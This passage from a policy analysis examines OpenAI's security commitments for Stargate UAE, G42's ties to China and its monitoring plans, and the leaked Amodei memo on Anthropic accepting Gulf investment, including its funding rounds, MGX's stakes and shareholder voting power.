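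- bans on carrying storage devices in or out, and two-person rules for sensitive work;
- research into remote "kill switches" that could cut off the data center or wipe its data.

In 2024 OpenAI said much of this still needed research and investment. The 2025 paper does not list which measures OpenAI has since put into use or which it will install in Abu Dhabi.

OpenAI promised to continuously oversee everyone with access to its information systems, intellectual property and models, and said no person or entity would get such access "without our direct approval". Under this commitment, the firmest of the three, G42 could not give its own staff access to OpenAI's models unless OpenAI approved.

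OpenAI did not say what it would require of the people it approves, such as background checks or limits on nationality. The promise also covers only access to OpenAI's systems, not to the building. Electricians and guards can enter a data center without a login, so OpenAI would have to rely on encryption and physical controls to keep them away from the model weights. If the Emirati government demanded entry, OpenAI's refusal to approve it would do little to stop officials from entering.

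OpenAI said that some advanced models might pose risks "incompatible with certain deployment environments", and that it would evaluate each new model before deploying it. It would judge those risks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe harms from its models. This gives OpenAI a stated reason to keep its strongest model out of Abu Dhabi, even if the Emirati side wants it. But OpenAI conducts the review itself and did not promise to publish the results. If it had committed to filling a gigawatt of capacity, it would also have a commercial reason to find a model suitable.

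### Gaps in the commitments

OpenAI wrote that its partnerships should meet "the highest standards of security and compliance" but named no standard, so the paper provides no way to check whether the Abu Dhabi site complies. In its 2024 post, OpenAI was more specific, referring to established families of security standards and saying it expected new ones for AI.

OpenAI also offered no outside auditor for Stargate UAE. In 2024 it had written that AI infrastructure "must be audited" because developers need assurance when they use someone else's facilities. The same reasoning applies here, arguably more strongly, because the US government has no export control specific to model weights and so now depends on OpenAI's precautions.

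The largest gap is that OpenAI has not said whether its most capable models will be in Abu Dhabi, or whether it will train such models there. Some weights will certainly be on site, because OpenAI has to keep a copy of a model's weights in the cluster to answer users from it. One of the paper's guiding principles is to "maintain the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America", which suggests that the largest training runs will stay in the United States but does not rule out training a frontier model abroad. The promised review would not settle the matter either, because it comes before deployment, and a model trained in Abu Dhabi would have been there for months by then.

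### G42's ties to China

OpenAI's promises also depend on G42, the company that builds the site. G42 was founded in 2018, and its chairman and controlling shareholder is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser. Huawei once supplied it with servers and other data center equipment, and in late 2023 Xiao promised to phase out purchases from Huawei, as Fortune (2023) reported. G42 also had links to ByteDance, TikTok's parent, and to the Chinese biotech company BGI Genomics. By 2024 it was selling those stakes in exchange for assured access to American technology, according to Fortune (2024).

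Critics doubt that the break is complete or will last. A report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee said that G42 had alarmed US intelligence agencies, and that Xiao had deepened G42's business with companies associated with the Chinese military. It also said that Xiao had earlier run a social media app that US intelligence agencies identified as an Emirati spy tool. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, urged the administration to consider suspending further technology transfers to the UAE.

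In June 2025, a month after the deal, American officials had still not settled the security conditions for the chips, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. In October, Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reported that Washington had apparently cleared exports only for American companies in the UAE. G42 responded that it had the protocols to house and own the most advanced chips safely.

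G42 later announced a monitoring framework that addresses the risks OpenAI's paper mostly leaves to others. It would verify where each American chip is and who controls it, which would help detect diversion. It would also track how the chips are used, which is relevant to remote access. The chips would operate in a "Regulated Technology Environment" with staff screening, activity logs and controls aligned with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalog of security measures. OpenAI had not named a standard, though G42 did not promise certification against the one it named.

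Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of Core42, said that trust has to be "engineered directly into the compute layer". In July 2026 he also argued that the UAE's improved export status would strengthen AI security, and he called some commentary on the change inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

The G42 plan is a better answer to the smuggling objection than a promise of good conduct, provided that American officials can check the data for themselves. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told Congress in February 2026 that the system would let officials confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of export rules. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that he also said G42 had, to the best of his knowledge, cut its ties to China. But G42 described the system as something it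 intended to build, and neither side has published evidence that it works.

### Offshoring and "democratic rails"

Anthropic's worry that Gulf clusters would displace American ones applies to Stargate UAE. US officials evidently considered this too, since BIS asserted in the Federal Register that license-free exports to the UAE would not compromise the buildup of digital infrastructure in the United States. OpenAI's answer is the matching investment. In AAP's press release *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, Xiao likewise promised that G42 would match in the United States what it built in the UAE.

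That is a good answer if American projects lack money, but a weaker one if they lack chips, transformers or power, as Anthropic argued, because Emirati investment in Texas does not increase the supply of GB300s. The partners' announcements do not include how much of the matching money the UAE has paid or what it has built.

OpenAI's Chris Lehane presented Stargate UAE as a chance to develop AI within "democratic rails". Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow, criticized that phrase in the Financial Times article *The US government has most to gain from ‘OpenAI for countries’*. She noted that the research group Freedom House rates the UAE "Not Free", with 18 points out of 100, and that the US State Department has documented political prisoners and widespread censorship there. She also doubted that partners would gain the sovereignty OpenAI advertised, since American law can compel American companies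 to hand over data they store abroad.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the program in May 2025 by arguing that countries should shape their own AI. "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering", he said, according to Schwartz (2025), in *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*. This appeals to a country that fears dependence on Silicon Valley, but it does not answer Schaake's first objection, because in the UAE an unelected government would do the steering. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the platform will let every Emirati government agency connect its data to advanced models.

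OpenAI came closer to addressing the problem in July 2026, when it published principles for national security and law enforcement work. It conceded that some important US allies or partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". OpenAI named no country, but the description fits the UAE. With such partners, strategic alignment may count but should not be decisive on its own, and OpenAI would also consider democratic governance, human rights, oversight and the risks of the particular use.

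The principles rule out certain uses for any partner, including mass domestic surveillance and decisions to use force without appropriate human judgment. They also allow OpenAI to suspend or end a partnership. They are more concrete than the 2025 language about democratic AI, but they have two weaknesses. Part of the surveillance ban covers only "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, and authorization is easy to get in a country with few checks on the executive. OpenAI also plans to develop the principles through precedents, but it committed to sharing those only within the company, so outsiders may never learn whether it has refused an Emirati request.

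OpenAI has become more involved in Abu Dhabi. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reported new agreements with the emirate's government, sovereign investors and energy companies. Funds from the region were also reportedly in talks to join an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. If they invest, OpenAI would have more to lose by enforcing its principles against a partner that also funds it.

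### Talks on American ownership of G42

In April 2027, G42 may lose its right to import chips without a license unless it becomes a US company. According to TNW, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to create a new entity in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment on the talks. It already has American shareholders, including Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024 and got a board seat and the right to audit G42's use of Microsoft technology.

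A sale would meet the ownership condition that OpenAI had proposed for Tier II countries. It would also give US authorities a parent company to penalize if G42 broke the export rules, but the chips would remain in Abu Dhabi, within the Emirati government's reach.

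## Amodei's leaked memo and Anthropic's Gulf investors

Two months after the launch of Stargate UAE, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message and published long extracts. Oladimeji (2025), in *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*, dates it to July 20, 2025. Anthropic had spent that spring asking Washington for tight chip controls, and in much of the memo Amodei explained why the company could take Gulf money while opposing Gulf data centers.

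### The argument in the memo

Amodei saw "a truly giant amount of capital in the Middle East", which he put at $100 billion or more. He thought access to it would make it much easier for Anthropic to stay at the frontier. The company's next funding round, that September, raised $13 billion in total.

Amodei wrote that AI is likely to become the most powerful technology in the world, so its supply chain is "dangerous to hand to authoritarian governments", which could use it for military dominance or to gain leverage over democracies. He gave this as the reason Anthropic opposed both large training clusters in the Middle East and sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. He considered a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" different because it would give a government a share of Anthropic's profits but no part of the supply chain.

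Amodei thought the money carried risks, because investors who might pay into future rounds would have "some soft power" and Anthropic could find it harder to refuse their requests later. He also worried that the largest sums might not be available without concessions. He proposed that Anthropic find out how much it could raise without making any, probably "many billions", and "then hold firm if they ask".

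He also conceded that "dictators" would probably profit from the investments. He called this "a real downside" and was unhappy about it, but he thought a company could hardly do business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

In a section titled "Erosion of Standards", Amodei blamed competition. Anthropic had wanted the government to block big data centers in the Middle East, because otherwise companies would gain an advantage by getting ever closer to the region's governments, but that effort had failed. He wrote that rivals now typically seemed to think it was fine to move their largest training runs, of five gigawatts, to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. That position went further than anything OpenAI had announced for Stargate UAE.

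Anthropic was more guarded in public. Spokesperson Christopher Nulty told WIRED that the company had always believed the supply chain of frontier AI "should be on American soil", and that it served the Middle East commercially under its usage policy. This was consistent with the memo, but Nulty defended the part of Anthropic's position that had not changed and did not address the investments.

### Gulf money before the memo

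Anthropic already had Gulf shareholders, though it had not sought them. The crypto exchange FTX had bought a large stake before it collapsed, and its bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024. The largest buyer was a subsidiary of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, which paid about $500 million. DAMAC, a Dubai property group, paid $50 million for about 1.67 million shares, or $30 each, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. The money went to FTX's creditors, so the sale did not make Anthropic dependent on Gulf investors for funds.

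The American Bazaar cites a CNBC report that Anthropic had declined Saudi money over national security concerns. The memo's distinction between money and infrastructure does not explain that refusal, since a passive stake would be just as passive if a Saudi fund held it. Either Anthropic had concerns about Saudi Arabia that it did not have about the UAE and Qatar, or it had relaxed its standard. WIRED noted that the company had not said whether its stance on Saudi Arabia had changed.

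### Favoring a ban and acting without one

Amodei expected accusations of hypocrisy. He argued that a company can call for a ban on something and then, if that fails and everyone else is doing it, reluctantly do it too without being inconsistent.

This is a collective-action problem. Suppose two AI labs are each deciding whether to take Gulf money. Each lab that takes it gains 3, but its decision also lowers both labs' payoffs by 2, because authoritarian governments gain influence over the industry. The table lists Lab A's payoff first and Lab B's second.

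| | Lab B declines | Lab B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A declines** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **Lab A accepts** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Each lab does better by 1 if it accepts the money, whatever the other does. So both accept and end up at −1, although both would prefer the 0 they would get under a ban. A lab in this position can sincerely campaign for a ban and still take the money if there isn't one, so Amodei is right that the two are consistent.

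Consistency is an easy standard to meet, however. The table covers only the effects on the two labs. When one lab accepts, it gains 1 and the other loses 2. If the rest of the world also loses 4 each time, a lab that cared enough about others' losses would decline even if its rival accepted. Anthropic has said that it must care about such losses to some degree. It is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, explains that such a company has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct materially affects.

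To justify taking the money, then, Amodei must also assume that the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier than with only its rivals there. If that benefit is large enough, taking the money can be the right choice from outsiders' point of view too. Readers who doubt that Anthropic is much safer than its competitors will find this part of the memo unconvincing, whatever they think of Gulf governments.

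The principle Amodei applied is also a better fit for building a data center in Abu Dhabi than for selling shares to an Abu Dhabi fund. The ban Anthropic sought and failed to get concerned data centers and chips. Its 2025 filings on chip exports did not ask Washington to stop AI companies from raising money in the Gulf.

### The line at data centers

As stated, the principle would permit Anthropic to train models in the Gulf, because the company had asked for restrictions, the government had not imposed them, and by Amodei's account its competitors were going ahead. Amodei still ruled out training there. But he saw serving Gulf customers as "pure positive", provided that Anthropic built no data centers in the region and enforced its acceptable use rules.

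His claim about the supply chain, which concerns the size of the harm, supports this line. In the example above, suppose that a training cluster harms each lab by 5 instead of 2, while its owner still gains 3. Building one then leaves a lab worse off by 2 whatever its rival does, so it should refuse with or without a ban. Clusters also seem the more dangerous concession because a host government can enter or seize a data center, whereas an investor cannot easily take back money the company has already received.

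The line would be harder to defend if most of the harm came from the first cluster. Once the UAE hosts a gigawatt of American chips running OpenAI's models, a second company's cluster might add little to the country's power, so Anthropic would achieve less by holding back while giving up just as much. The memo does not address this possibility. Amodei used the same reasoning to excuse the investments, so a future chief executive could extend it to data centers without changing the principle.

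Investors can also spend their returns on infrastructure. By November 2026 the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX had a paper profit of about $20 billion on Anthropic, equal to two-thirds of what Reuters says Stargate UAE will cost. This is a limited objection, because Abu Dhabi was already rich and its data centers depend more on American permission to buy chips than on cash. Still, calling an investment "purely financial" describes the investor's rights and gives little information about what the investor can do with the returns.

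It is unclear whether Anthropic uses any compute in the Gulf or has contracted for some. Amodei's condition was about building data centers, but a company can rent capacity from a cloud provider instead. Renting would still put model weights on machines in the region. Anthropic would itself need a license to bring advanced chips to the UAE, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft would not, and each could host Claude there.

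### The investments that followed

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, was the first Gulf state fund to invest in Anthropic after the memo. Anthropic listed it among the significant investors in its Series F round in September 2025, about six weeks after the memo. MGX was one of several co-leads of the next round.

| Date | Round | Total raised | Anthropic's valuation | Gulf state investors |
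|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion | QIA |
| February 2026 | Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX (co-lead), QIA |
| May 2026 | Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX, QIA |
| November 2026 | Public offering | $93.5 billion | About $1.7 trillion after the first day | MGX |

TechBriefly (2026) reports that QIA and MGX invested in Anthropic's Series G, which the Singaporean fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue led. Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that QIA also invested in Series H. Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, reports that MGX invested in that round too and bought more shares in the public offering. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares in the offering at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026).

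The totals cover all investors, and the Gulf funds' own contributions are mostly unknown. bne IntelliNews' *Qatar backs AI firm Anthropic in $13bn Series F* (2025) noted that the size of QIA's investment was undisclosed. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm's stake showed an unrealized gain of about $20 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. The stake must have been worth more than the gain, so MGX owned at least 1.1% or 1.2% of the company. Varghese writes that MGX already had a stake before Series G, without saying when or how the firm acquired it.

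DAMAC also kept buying Anthropic shares. Its chairman, Hussain Sajwani, says his stake is worth about $3 billion. Forbes puts it at $1.9 billion, or roughly 0.1% of the company, and traces nearly three-quarters of it to the FTX sale.

The sums were large, but Anthropic probably did not need the Gulf's share as badly as Amodei had feared. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion on hand, so it had hardly touched its investors' money. The unspent money may still have been useful, because chip suppliers and data center owners may only sign long contracts with a customer that visibly has the cash, and Anthropic signed a great many.

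### MGX and Sheikh Tahnoun

Abu Dhabi set up MGX, which owns part of Anthropic, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. G42 is building Stargate UAE, OpenAI's data center in Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Tahnoun, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both MGX and G42.

This makes Amodei's separation of money from infrastructure harder to maintain in practice. Sheikh Tahnoun has an interest in where Anthropic puts its chips, since more American tenants would help G42, and he could raise the matter in either role. The separation would be easier to trust if the investor were a pension fund with no such interest. This does not mean that Sheikh Tahnoun has asked Anthropic for anything.

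MGX has invested more widely in OpenAI's ventures. It was one of the original funders of the American Stargate venture and later co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, which Varghese counts as MGX's fifth follow-on investment in the company. It also joined a $20 billion round at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

Some of MGX's money now comes from outside investors. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) describes a fund that had already invested in OpenAI and xAI, among others. The fund's final size was $49 billion, $4 billion above its target.

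MGX owns parts of three competitors, which suggests that it wants a share of whichever company wins, as a financial investor would. Holding all three also weakens any single threat to withhold money, because a developer that refuses a request knows that MGX has reasons to keep its stake anyway. But it gives MGX an unusual view of the industry. At a meeting in October 2026, its directors discussed revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI together. Rivals that share an investor have to trust it not to pass on what it learns from each, and that trust matters more when a national security adviser chairs the investor's board.

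### Votes, directors and information

Anthropic's corporate structure leaves Gulf shareholders with very little formal power. When Anthropic went public, it issued a single Class F share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. The share has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, so the founders could outvote MGX and all other shareholders combined. Class A shares, the kind Anthropic sold to the public, have one vote each and split the remaining 49.9%.

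Amazon, Google and other business partners hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote. MGX bought Class A shares in the public offering. The class of its earlier shares is less certain but hardly matters. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives Amazon's stake as 14.6% and Google's as 13.4%, so Class A makes up at most 72% of the stock. If MGX held 1.5% of Anthropic, all in Class A, it would have about 1% of the general vote.

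That vote elects only three of the seven directors. The other four are elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This weakens the trust's independence but gives outside investors no additional influence.

Investors in private companies often negotiate for information rights, such as regular financial reports or a seat as a board observer. It is not known whether QIA or MGX did so before Anthropic's listing. Such rights would have mattered more then, because Anthropic must now publish its results every quarter, which gives all its shareholders the same basic figures.

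The S-1 terms address the memo's concern about "leverage" in the legal sense, but they do not remove the soft power Amodei described, which came from the hope of future investment, not from votes. Anthropic's position against that soft power improved in 2026. The seven companies that bought $26 billion of stock alongside the public offering were all technology companies, and none were from the Gulf. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion in total after fees. It had about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due in the twelve months from the end of September, so it could turn down a Gulf investor in the near term without running short of money.

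Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Revenue will have to cover most of that. If revenue grows more slowly than expected, the company may again want very large sums from the few investors who can provide them.

It is hard to judge from outside whether Anthropic has held firm so far. Its May 2026 paper on China did not repeat its request for agreements on large overseas clusters, an omission that an Emirati investor would welcome. But the rule behind that request was no longer being enforced by then, and in September the company backed the Chip Security Act, which could expose smuggling through the Gulf. Anthropic's public record does not look like that of a company that has gone quiet to please its investors, but it would not show any request that Anthropic refused or granted in private.

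### The charge of a double standard

The May paper drew the most direct public attack on the investments. In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, an article in The Intercept, Biddle (2026) accused Anthropic of a "double standard on authoritarianism". The paper argued that democracies must lead in AI and listed the Chinese government's uses of AI for censorship, hacking and repression, but did not mention that the government of Abu Dhabi, which Biddle called a repressive dictatorship, owned part of Anthropic.

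Biddle added that the United States already uses AI for intelligence, military work and the repression of minorities. That is an objection to Anthropic's whole view of American leadership, and it would apply even if the company had no foreign shareholders.

The main charge is that the investments contradict the policy. Anthropic could respond that its paper was about who controls advanced chips and models, and that a shareholder with about 1% of the votes controls neither. This is essentially the memo's argument, and it is a reasonable one. The ownership was also not secret, since Anthropic itself had named QIA as an investor in 2025.

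The answer is a weaker defense of the omission. Anthropic warned about authoritarian regimes in general, as Amodei had in earlier writing, and not only about China's power or its rivalry with the United States. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* recalls his view that "democracies need to be able to set the terms" on which powerful AI arrives. A reader weighing that argument would want to know that two Gulf monarchies stand to profit from Anthropic's success, and that its chief executive had privately called this a real downside. In the memo, Amodei had predicted such criticism under the heading "Comms Headaches" and attributed it to outsiders who are "always looking for hypocrisy" and understand the substance poorly. But Biddle's complaint about disclosure does not depend on misunderstanding the substance, and a sentence in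 the May paper disclosing the Gulf investment would have answered it.
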